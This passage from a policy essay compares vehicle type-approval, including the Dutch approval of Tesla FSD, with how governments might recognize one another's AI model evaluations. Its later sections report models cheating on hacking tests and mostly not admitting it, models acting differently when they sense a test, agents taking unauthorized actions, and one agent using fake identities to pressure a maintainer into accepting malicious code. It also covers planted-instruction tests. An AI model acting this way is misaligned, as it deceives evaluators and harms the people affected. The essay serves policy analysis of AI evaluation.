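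RDW answered its critics in general terms in its *Explanation of the type approval of FSD Supervised*. It states that it assessed and tested the system for more than 18 months, and that continuous driver monitoring makes the system at least as safe as other driver assistance systems. In the United States, a congressman asked NHTSA in September whether Tesla's driver monitoring works, after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep at the wheel. RDW says that the American and European versions are not comparable, so the American footage proves little about the European one. But outsiders can't check how much the versions differ, because the safety file behind the Dutch approval is sealed. *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep* (Popa, 2026) reports that Tesla has asked for the file to stay sealed.

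Lambert summarizes emails about the review that Reuters obtained. In April 2025 Tesla called RDW's bill of 365,000 euros for five months' work "extremely high" and withheld payment until it received an hour-by-hour account. A week later an RDW employee invited Tesla to suggest how the authority might reduce its effort. Tesla also argued that its own test reports should be enough, without an inspector traveling to witness the tests, and RDW offered to monitor some tests remotely. When Tesla resisted a meeting about its software updates, an RDW employee replied that the authority did not want to "dive too deep in technical details".

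The emails show RDW easing its scrutiny of software updates, the part of the product most likely to change after approval. A country that accepted the approval could not have learned this from the certificate. The emails do not show that RDW missed a fault, and reviewers often negotiate over costs and travel.

The version of the software first approved could exceed the speed limit by up to 50 percent, so it could drive at 75 km/h in a 50 km/h zone. Speed was among the concerns about the EU decision, and on October 6 the committee continued its discussion instead of voting (Loupia, 2026, *Tesla repousse encore l’arrivée de son FSD dans l’Union européenne*). On November 3, RDW announced that it had approved changes requested by Tesla that cut the margin to 10 percent (Afonso, 2026, *Tesla FSD Speed Margin Cut to 10% From 50% as Dutch Regulator*).

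RDW had found the 50 percent margin acceptable, but other governments apparently had not, and no measurement could have settled who was right. The governments that could still refuse the approval probably helped bring about the lower limit, although Tesla may have had other reasons for the change. Under ordinary mutual recognition, they would have had to accept the earlier margin first and then argue that it broke the regulation. The new limit applies across Europe, so a later decision by one authority can matter a great deal to others.

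Germany's transport minister backed quick EU-wide approval in October (Stan (2026), *Germany backs EU approval of Tesla’s driver-assistance software*). Tesla has since renamed the system Tesla Assisted Driving, and the committee may vote on December 15 (ETSC's *Q&A* (2026)). If the Commission authorizes the exemption, every member state will have to accept the approval, including those still undecided after months of examining it. If the Commission refuses, RDW must withdraw the approval six months later, but cars built under it before then could still be sold in the countries that had accepted it.

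## Recognizing foreign AI test results or sharing test methods

A driving system does one job, and regulators know what doing it badly looks like, but a general-purpose AI model can do anything from drafting a letter or fixing software to helping someone break into a hospital's computers. Governments now test the most advanced models for dangerous abilities, such as carrying out cyberattacks or helping people make biological weapons. No treaty obliges a government to accept another's results, so governments could still agree to recognize each other's tests, much as in the 1958 Agreement, develop shared test methods without mutual recognition, much as in the 1998 Agreement, or do neither.

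### What governments share in late 2026

The main forum is the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES). Its members are government testing institutes and offices from Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. It began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. It changed its name after a meeting in San Diego in December 2025, when the United Kingdom became its coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*.

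The network writes guidance and runs joint tests. It resembles the 1998 Agreement more than the 1958 Agreement because its members share methods but do not have to accept one another's test results. It is looser than even the 1998 Agreement, which requires a country that votes for a rule to consider adopting it.

Members met in Seoul in July 2026 and completed their first guidance document, according to *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) by the British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI). The document, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), covers tests that a computer can grade, such as multiple-choice questions. It leaves out tests of safeguards, the interpretation of results, and tests of AI agents, which are models that use tools to carry out longer tasks. Governments would need to agree on all three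 before they could accept one another's findings on hacking. The network plans to work on agents next.

The United States has avoided binding commitments. Its testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). NIST (2026) wrote in February that the center would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network.

The United States and the United Kingdom have worked together more closely than the network as a whole. Their institutes had a memorandum of understanding by October 2024, according to UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*. The following month they published results for a version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, though MLex's *US and UK AI Safety Institutes' first 'joint' test results* (2024) describes these as "separate but complementary tests". In December 2024 they published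 a joint pre-release evaluation of OpenAI's o1 (NIST's *Pre-Deployment Evaluation of OpenAI's o1 Model*). The technical report by US AISI and UK AISI (2024) covers biological, cyber and software abilities. Neither government approved the model or had to accept the other's conclusions.

EU law has rules for foreign assessors, but they do not cover general-purpose models. Article 39 of the AI Act lets an assessment body outside the EU do the work of a European one if its country has an agreement with the EU and the body meets the Act's requirements or an equivalent standard. These bodies assess certain high-risk systems, such as some that identify people by their faces. Developers of the most powerful general-purpose models must evaluate the models themselves, and the European Commission can run its own evaluation or appoint independent experts. The Commission could consider a British or American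 finding, but not as a substitute for its own judgment.

American developers take part in government testing voluntarily. In August 2026, the White House finalized a framework for testing models' hacking abilities (Stanciuc, *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers*, 2026). It decided not to publish the framework, according to *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026). Bills in Congress would create a federal evaluator with legal powers, but none had become law by early December 2026.

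### Running the same test in several countries

*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek et al., 2026) reviews the three joint testing exercises that the network had published by then. *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng et al., 2026) describes the newest of these, from July 2025, which tested AI agents. The United States was not among the nine members that took part, although the hacking tests used software that the American center had written.

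Singapore led the part on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and gave two agents 156 tasks in each of nine languages. Some tasks were harmful, such as finding a fake passport. Others were harmless but involved a file with a planted instruction, for example to send the user's money to a stranger. To pass, an agent usually had to refuse the harmful task or ignore the planted instruction. The larger model passed 33 to 57 percent of the tasks, depending on the language, and the smaller one passed 14 to 35 percent.

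With 156 tasks, chance alone gives the larger model's average pass rate of 46 percent a margin of error of about 8 points either way. Grading adds more uncertainty. Both people and two other AI models graded the agents' work, and the AI graders disagreed with the people in 15 to 41 percent of cases, depending on the grader and the language. The AI graders were mostly more lenient. Two countries could therefore run an identical test and report quite different results because one used human graders and the other used AI graders.

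The United Kingdom led the part on hacking. The British and Australian institutes and the EU's AI Office ran the tests, according to the European Commission's *AI Office contributes to the third-joint testing exercise* (2025). They gave two openly released models 119 puzzles from two collections. In most of the puzzles, an agent had to find a hidden piece of text by breaking into a system or decoding a file. Each agent had ten attempts at each puzzle. The testers first ran a baseline to check that their set-ups matched, and then each changed different settings.

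Most changes had little effect. Doubling the amount of text an agent could process produced almost no extra successes, but raising the setting that controls a model's randomness from 0.55 to 1.15 cut one model's average score on the easier puzzle collection by 39 percent. The choice of puzzles had the largest effect, with the same model succeeding in about 68 percent of attempts on one collection and 11 percent on the other.

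Seah and colleagues pooled the hacking results, so the clearest comparison between institutes still comes from the network's first trial in late 2024. The American, British and Singaporean institutes tested one model, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, on the same public question sets. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* gives the scores:

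| Institute | School math problems | Reading comprehension |
|---|---|---|
| Singapore | 96.2, corrected from 89.9 | 77.5 |
| United Kingdom | 94.8 | 73.3 |
| United States | 96.4 | 82.7 |

On the math problems, all three institutes showed the model eight worked examples, yet their original scores differed by up to 6.5 points. They shared their code and traced the differences to how they extracted answers from the model's output and how long they allowed that output to be. After they corrected for this, the scores were within 1.6 points of one another.

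On the reading test, the British and Singaporean teams gave the model basic instructions, while the American team told it to reason step by step and spent extra time refining the instructions. Neither approach was a mistake. If a law had required a score of 80, the model would have passed in the United States and failed in the other two countries.

### No common pass mark

AI tests have no agreed limits like those in a UN Regulation. The International Network of AI Safety Institutes warned that the results of its second testing exercise did not indicate whether a system was unsafe or fit for release (*Improving Methodologies for AI Model Evaluations Across Global Languages*, 2025).

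A pass mark would also become outdated quickly. Kovacs reported in *UK's Hardest AI Hacking Test Doesn't Survive Its First Round* (2026) that OpenAI's GPT-6 and GPT-6.2 Astra both beat UK AISI's most difficult simulated hacking target. They needed five hours, according to Euronews' *OpenAI models crack UK's toughest hacking test in five hours* (2026). Once every new model beats a test, the test no longer shows which models are more dangerous, and governments have to agree on a harder one.

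Countries would also have to agree on how to count successes. In the 2025 hacking exercise, each model had mixed results on about half of the easier puzzles, solving them in some of its ten attempts and failing in others. If a model succeeds at an attack 30 percent of the time, an institute that measures the average success rate will report 30 percent. An institute that measures the chance of at least one success in ten attempts will report 1 − 0.7¹⁰, or about 97 percent. The second measure probably suits hacking better, because an attacker can keep trying.

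The results also depend on how hard the testers try. A laboratory that handles a seat belt badly may wrongly pass or fail it, but a weak attempt to get a model to do something dangerous, such as hacking, will usually make the model look safer than it is. NAAIMES warns in its guidance that a poorly suited prompt "tells you little about what that model could do". It therefore lets testers adapt their instructions to each model when they want to find the limits of its abilities, though it recommends grading every model in the same way. That is sensible, but it means that two institutes could both follow the guidance and still get different scores.

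National law can change what counts as a failure. In the second exercise, Canadian reviewers found that some test questions about misuse made no sense under Canadian law. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of T. S. Eliot's *The Waste Land*, which had been out of copyright in Canada since 2016. Governments probably agree more about cyberattacks and biological weapons than about copyright, so a common limit would be easiest to reach for the most dangerous abilities.

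### A product that does not stay fixed

An AI model is harder to pin down than an approved type of vehicle, because testers and customers may use different versions.

In July 2026 UK AISI ran 122 tests in which agents tried to solve a hacking challenge. It found 19 unauthorized actions by the agents, according to eSecurity Planet's *UK AI tests found 19 unauthorized agent actions*. The institute had switched off some of the developers' safety mechanisms to measure the models' full abilities. Anthropic replied that the set-up did not represent any model it had deployed, and OpenAI said the conditions did not reflect ordinary use, as 张 reported in *部分美国AI模型在测试中被发现持续实施有害行为* (2026).

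The institute was right to remove the safeguards, because attackers will try to get around them, although customers do get a different product, as the companies said. A government that accepted such a finding would need to know whether it described the model with or without safeguards. If a model is acceptable only because of its safeguards, changing them could make the finding out of date.

Developers can also update the model itself. Carmakers have to work out whether new software affects an approved function, but this would be harder for a general-purpose model because its abilities overlap. Training a model to find mistakes in code could also make it better at finding flaws to attack, and the developer could only learn how much better by testing it again. A foreign government would then rely on the developer to decide which updates need a new test.

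When a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behavior, are public, any country can test exactly the model that another country tested, because the original file stays the same. But anyone can also retrain a copy and remove its safeguards, and no authority can check every copy as it would check a factory's output.

### Models that notice the test

Like Volkswagen's diesel software, AI models can sometimes tell that they are being tested, even though no engineer has programmed them to do so.

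The *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026) tested whether models acting as assistants in an AI laboratory would sabotage safety research. It found no sabotage by four models from Anthropic and OpenAI. The researchers cautioned that a model might misbehave only when confident of not being caught, and that the models' awareness of being tested complicated the results.

This awareness can also make a model look worse. In the 2025 exercise, one agent completed a task that involved inventing a fake identity, while remarking that people should use such simulations responsibly. It might have refused if the setting had seemed real. Seah and colleagues counted at least seven cases in English in which an agent seemed to know the situation was artificial.

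A high score can also mislead if the model cheated. In July 2026 UK AISI checked five advanced models for cheating on hacking tasks and found that all five had cheated, as Constantin reported in *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (2026). Most did not admit it when asked. A country that wants to rely on a foreign result therefore needs records of what the model did during the test as well as the score.

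### Testers whom other countries can check

AI institutes can retest a publicly available model, much as a Swiss laboratory can remeasure a Dutch-approved headlamp. In the second exercise, Japan and Australia reran some of Singapore's tests with the same settings but slightly different computing set-ups. Retesting unreleased models is much harder because the developer decides who gets access and how much. In the sabotage tests, UK AISI could read the full written reasoning of Anthropic's models but not that of OpenAI's GPT-5.

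Some secrecy about AI tests is also necessary. The network's guidance recommends keeping test questions private, because a model that has seen them in training will score higher than it should. Canada's institute argues for publishing as much as possible about a test but withholding details that could help people build weapons or get around safeguards. A car regulation can describe its crash test publicly because a carmaker that prepares for the test usually ends up with a safer car, whereas memorizing test questions doesn't make an AI model safer.

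Governments could share secret tests with trusted partners, but other countries would have to accept the results without seeing how the testers reached them. Because the White House's framework is unpublished, another government can hardly judge whether the American tests are as strict as its own.

Many countries also could not repeat the tests even if they had the details. Adan and colleagues recorded what each of the ten members did in the three exercises and found that the institutes that led an exercise also ran the models. Kenya, the only African member, wrote ten fraud tasks and the tools for them in 2025, but there is no published evidence that it ran a model. Adan and colleagues conclude that taking part in an evaluation does not by itself give a country authority over it.

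In aviation, the International Civil Aviation Organization, a UN agency, audits how well each country supervises its own airlines. In 2023 Robert Trager, a co-author of the paper on the joint exercises, and others proposed an international AI organization based partly on this model. It would certify countries' systems of oversight instead of individual companies, and members could refuse imports that relied on AI from uncertified countries. This would go further than the vehicle rules. It would require a treaty and considerable trust, since inspectors would need to see how a country tests its most sensitive models.

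### Withdrawing a finding and making it bind

AI institutes publish findings but do not grant approvals, so unlike a vehicle authority, they have no approval to withdraw. They can correct a score, as Singapore did after the first trial, but no rule requires them to notify everyone who relied on the old score.

A withdrawal could work faster for AI than for cars when a developer runs the model on its own computers, because the company could change or switch off the model for every customer at once. Volkswagen had to bring in cars one by one. But nobody can recall the copies after a company publishes a model's weights, so a government would have to be much surer of its finding before publication than a vehicle authority has to be before sale. The three months that an approval authority has to get a faulty headlamp corrected would also be too long if a model were helping people carry out attacks.

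A foreign test result also needs a law to give it force, and the AI institutes' memoranda and joint exercises do not provide one. A country would first need a domestic rule setting out what a model must pass before release, and many governments do not have one. Recognition would save little where developers do not need permission to release a model.

The United States objected to the 1958 Agreement on the ground that Congress had left decisions on compliance to NHTSA and the courts. The same objection would probably arise if Congress created a federal evaluator with the power to block dangerous AI models, unless the law also said when the evaluator could rely on a foreign test.

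### One model, two countries

Suppose a company in country A wants to sell access to a new AI model in both A and B. Government tests of a model's hacking ability combine many small tasks with simulated attacks. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that UK AISI uses 95 narrow tasks at four levels of difficulty. AISI also tests whether a model can complete a whole attack by itself.

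In a simple example, country A's only test is a simulated attack in which a model must break into a company's network and steal a file. Under A's rule, a model that succeeds even once in ten attempts needs extra safeguards before release. The model fails all ten times, so A clears it.

| | Recognition | Shared methods | Equivalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| What B must do | Allow sales without testing the model again | Nothing, or at most consider adopting the test | Nothing, unless it has found A's rule as protective as its own |
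| What B may do | Ask for A's test file, and restrict the model if it proves dangerous | Run the test, set a stricter limit or ignore the method | Accept A's rule in full, or with an extra requirement |
| What B learns | That the model passed, and more if it asks for the file | Its own result, which it can compare with A's | How well A's rule protects people, but little about this model |

A model that succeeds 26 percent of the time would still fail ten attempts in a row about 5 percent of the time, so A cannot use ten failures to rule out a success rate of about a quarter. If B recognized A's finding, it would also accept this uncertainty.

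Now suppose B's own testers write better instructions, and the model succeeds in three of ten attempts. Under recognition, B would have to take its evidence to A. If the treaty copied the 1958 Agreement, B could restrict the model on its own territory in the meantime, but A would decide whether to withdraw its finding. A might reply that the model had passed the agreed test and that B had used a different one.

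Under shared methods, B could immediately apply its own law to its own result. The two institutes would also have good reason to compare their records. B's instructions may have been better, but luck could explain part of the gap. If both institutes had tested identically and the model had succeeded in three of the twenty attempts, all three successes would have occurred in B's tests about one time in ten.

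Equivalence would apply if the two countries had different rules. For example, A might limit models' ability to hack, while B lets companies sell models that can hack if their safeguards block requests for help with attacks. B would have to judge whether A's rule prevents as much harm as its own. Vehicle regulators struggled with such comparisons even though they had decades of crash records. Records of AI-assisted attacks are much less complete, since victims may not know whether the attacker used AI, let alone which model. Even a successful comparison would go out of date as models changed, so equivalence looks like the least promising of these arrangements for now.

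### What recognition would save

The best argument for recognizing foreign test results is that few people can do these tests well. In the 2025 exercise, even with several institutes sharing the work, the hacking team had time to try only two variations of the agents' instructions and two of their tools, because the models took so long to finish. A country that recognized another's results could assign its own experts to something nobody had tested, such as how a model behaves in its national language.

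Recognition would also suit the pace of AI development. The American and British institutes had only a limited period to test o1 before OpenAI released it. If all ten members of the network wanted to test every model before its release, developers would have to delay releases or give each institute very little time. A small country would probably get no access, so it may have to choose between relying on a foreign test and having none.

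Repeated tests carry risks of their own. In the British tests of July 2026, one agent tried to plant malicious code in a public software project. It created several fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer, who noticed and refused the code, as 张 reported. If ten governments ran the same test, something like this would have ten chances to happen. More people would also handle unreleased models and secret attack methods, which criminals or foreign spies might steal.

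These benefits depend on the original test being good. If nine countries save money by relying on one institute, they also accept its mistakes, just as most of Europe accepted Germany's approval of Volkswagen's cars.

### What a second test would catch

The main benefit of shared methods is that a second institute can find errors in the first one's work. Singapore's math score for one model was 6.3 points too low, and the error was discovered because two other institutes had tested the same model. If they had simply recognized Singapore's result, the error might have lasted.

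Shared tools also reduce the work of repeating a test. For the hacking part of the second exercise, the members agreed on their instructions in advance and all used the British software package Inspect. The network reported that this made the review considerably faster than in the first trial. Governments can share tools this way without signing a treaty or changing their laws, which matters for the United States. The American center's hacking software was useful to other institutes in 2025 even though the center did not take part in the exercise.

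But countries that share a test method also share its errors. One puzzle in the 2025 exercise told the agents to use a file called "encrypt.txt", but the file was actually "encrypt.py". Four of one agent's ten attempts failed because of this mistake. Every country that used the puzzle unchanged would slightly underestimate models' capabilities, and their matching scores would seem to confirm one another. Institutes should therefore keep some tests of their own, since it took a non-standard test to expose Volkswagen's software.

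Shared methods can also arrive too late. The United States took almost 16 years to propose a standard based on the pedestrian GTR. The AI network finished its first guidance document only 20 months after it was founded, but the document covers question-and-answer tests, and in that time models learned to do far more than answer questions. Methods for testing agents will have to come out faster, and governments will have to replace them often.

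Governments could combine the two arrangements by recognizing only findings of danger. If A's records show that a model broke into the simulated network without cheating, B could require safeguards at once without repeating the attack, because later failed attempts to break in would not disprove the finding. If A finds nothing, B would treat the result as useful information but keep the right to test the model itself. This would reverse the 1958 Agreement, under which countries must accept one another's approvals but can decide whether to act on a warning. Developers would still face several tests before they could sell a model everywhere, so they would save much less than carmakers do.
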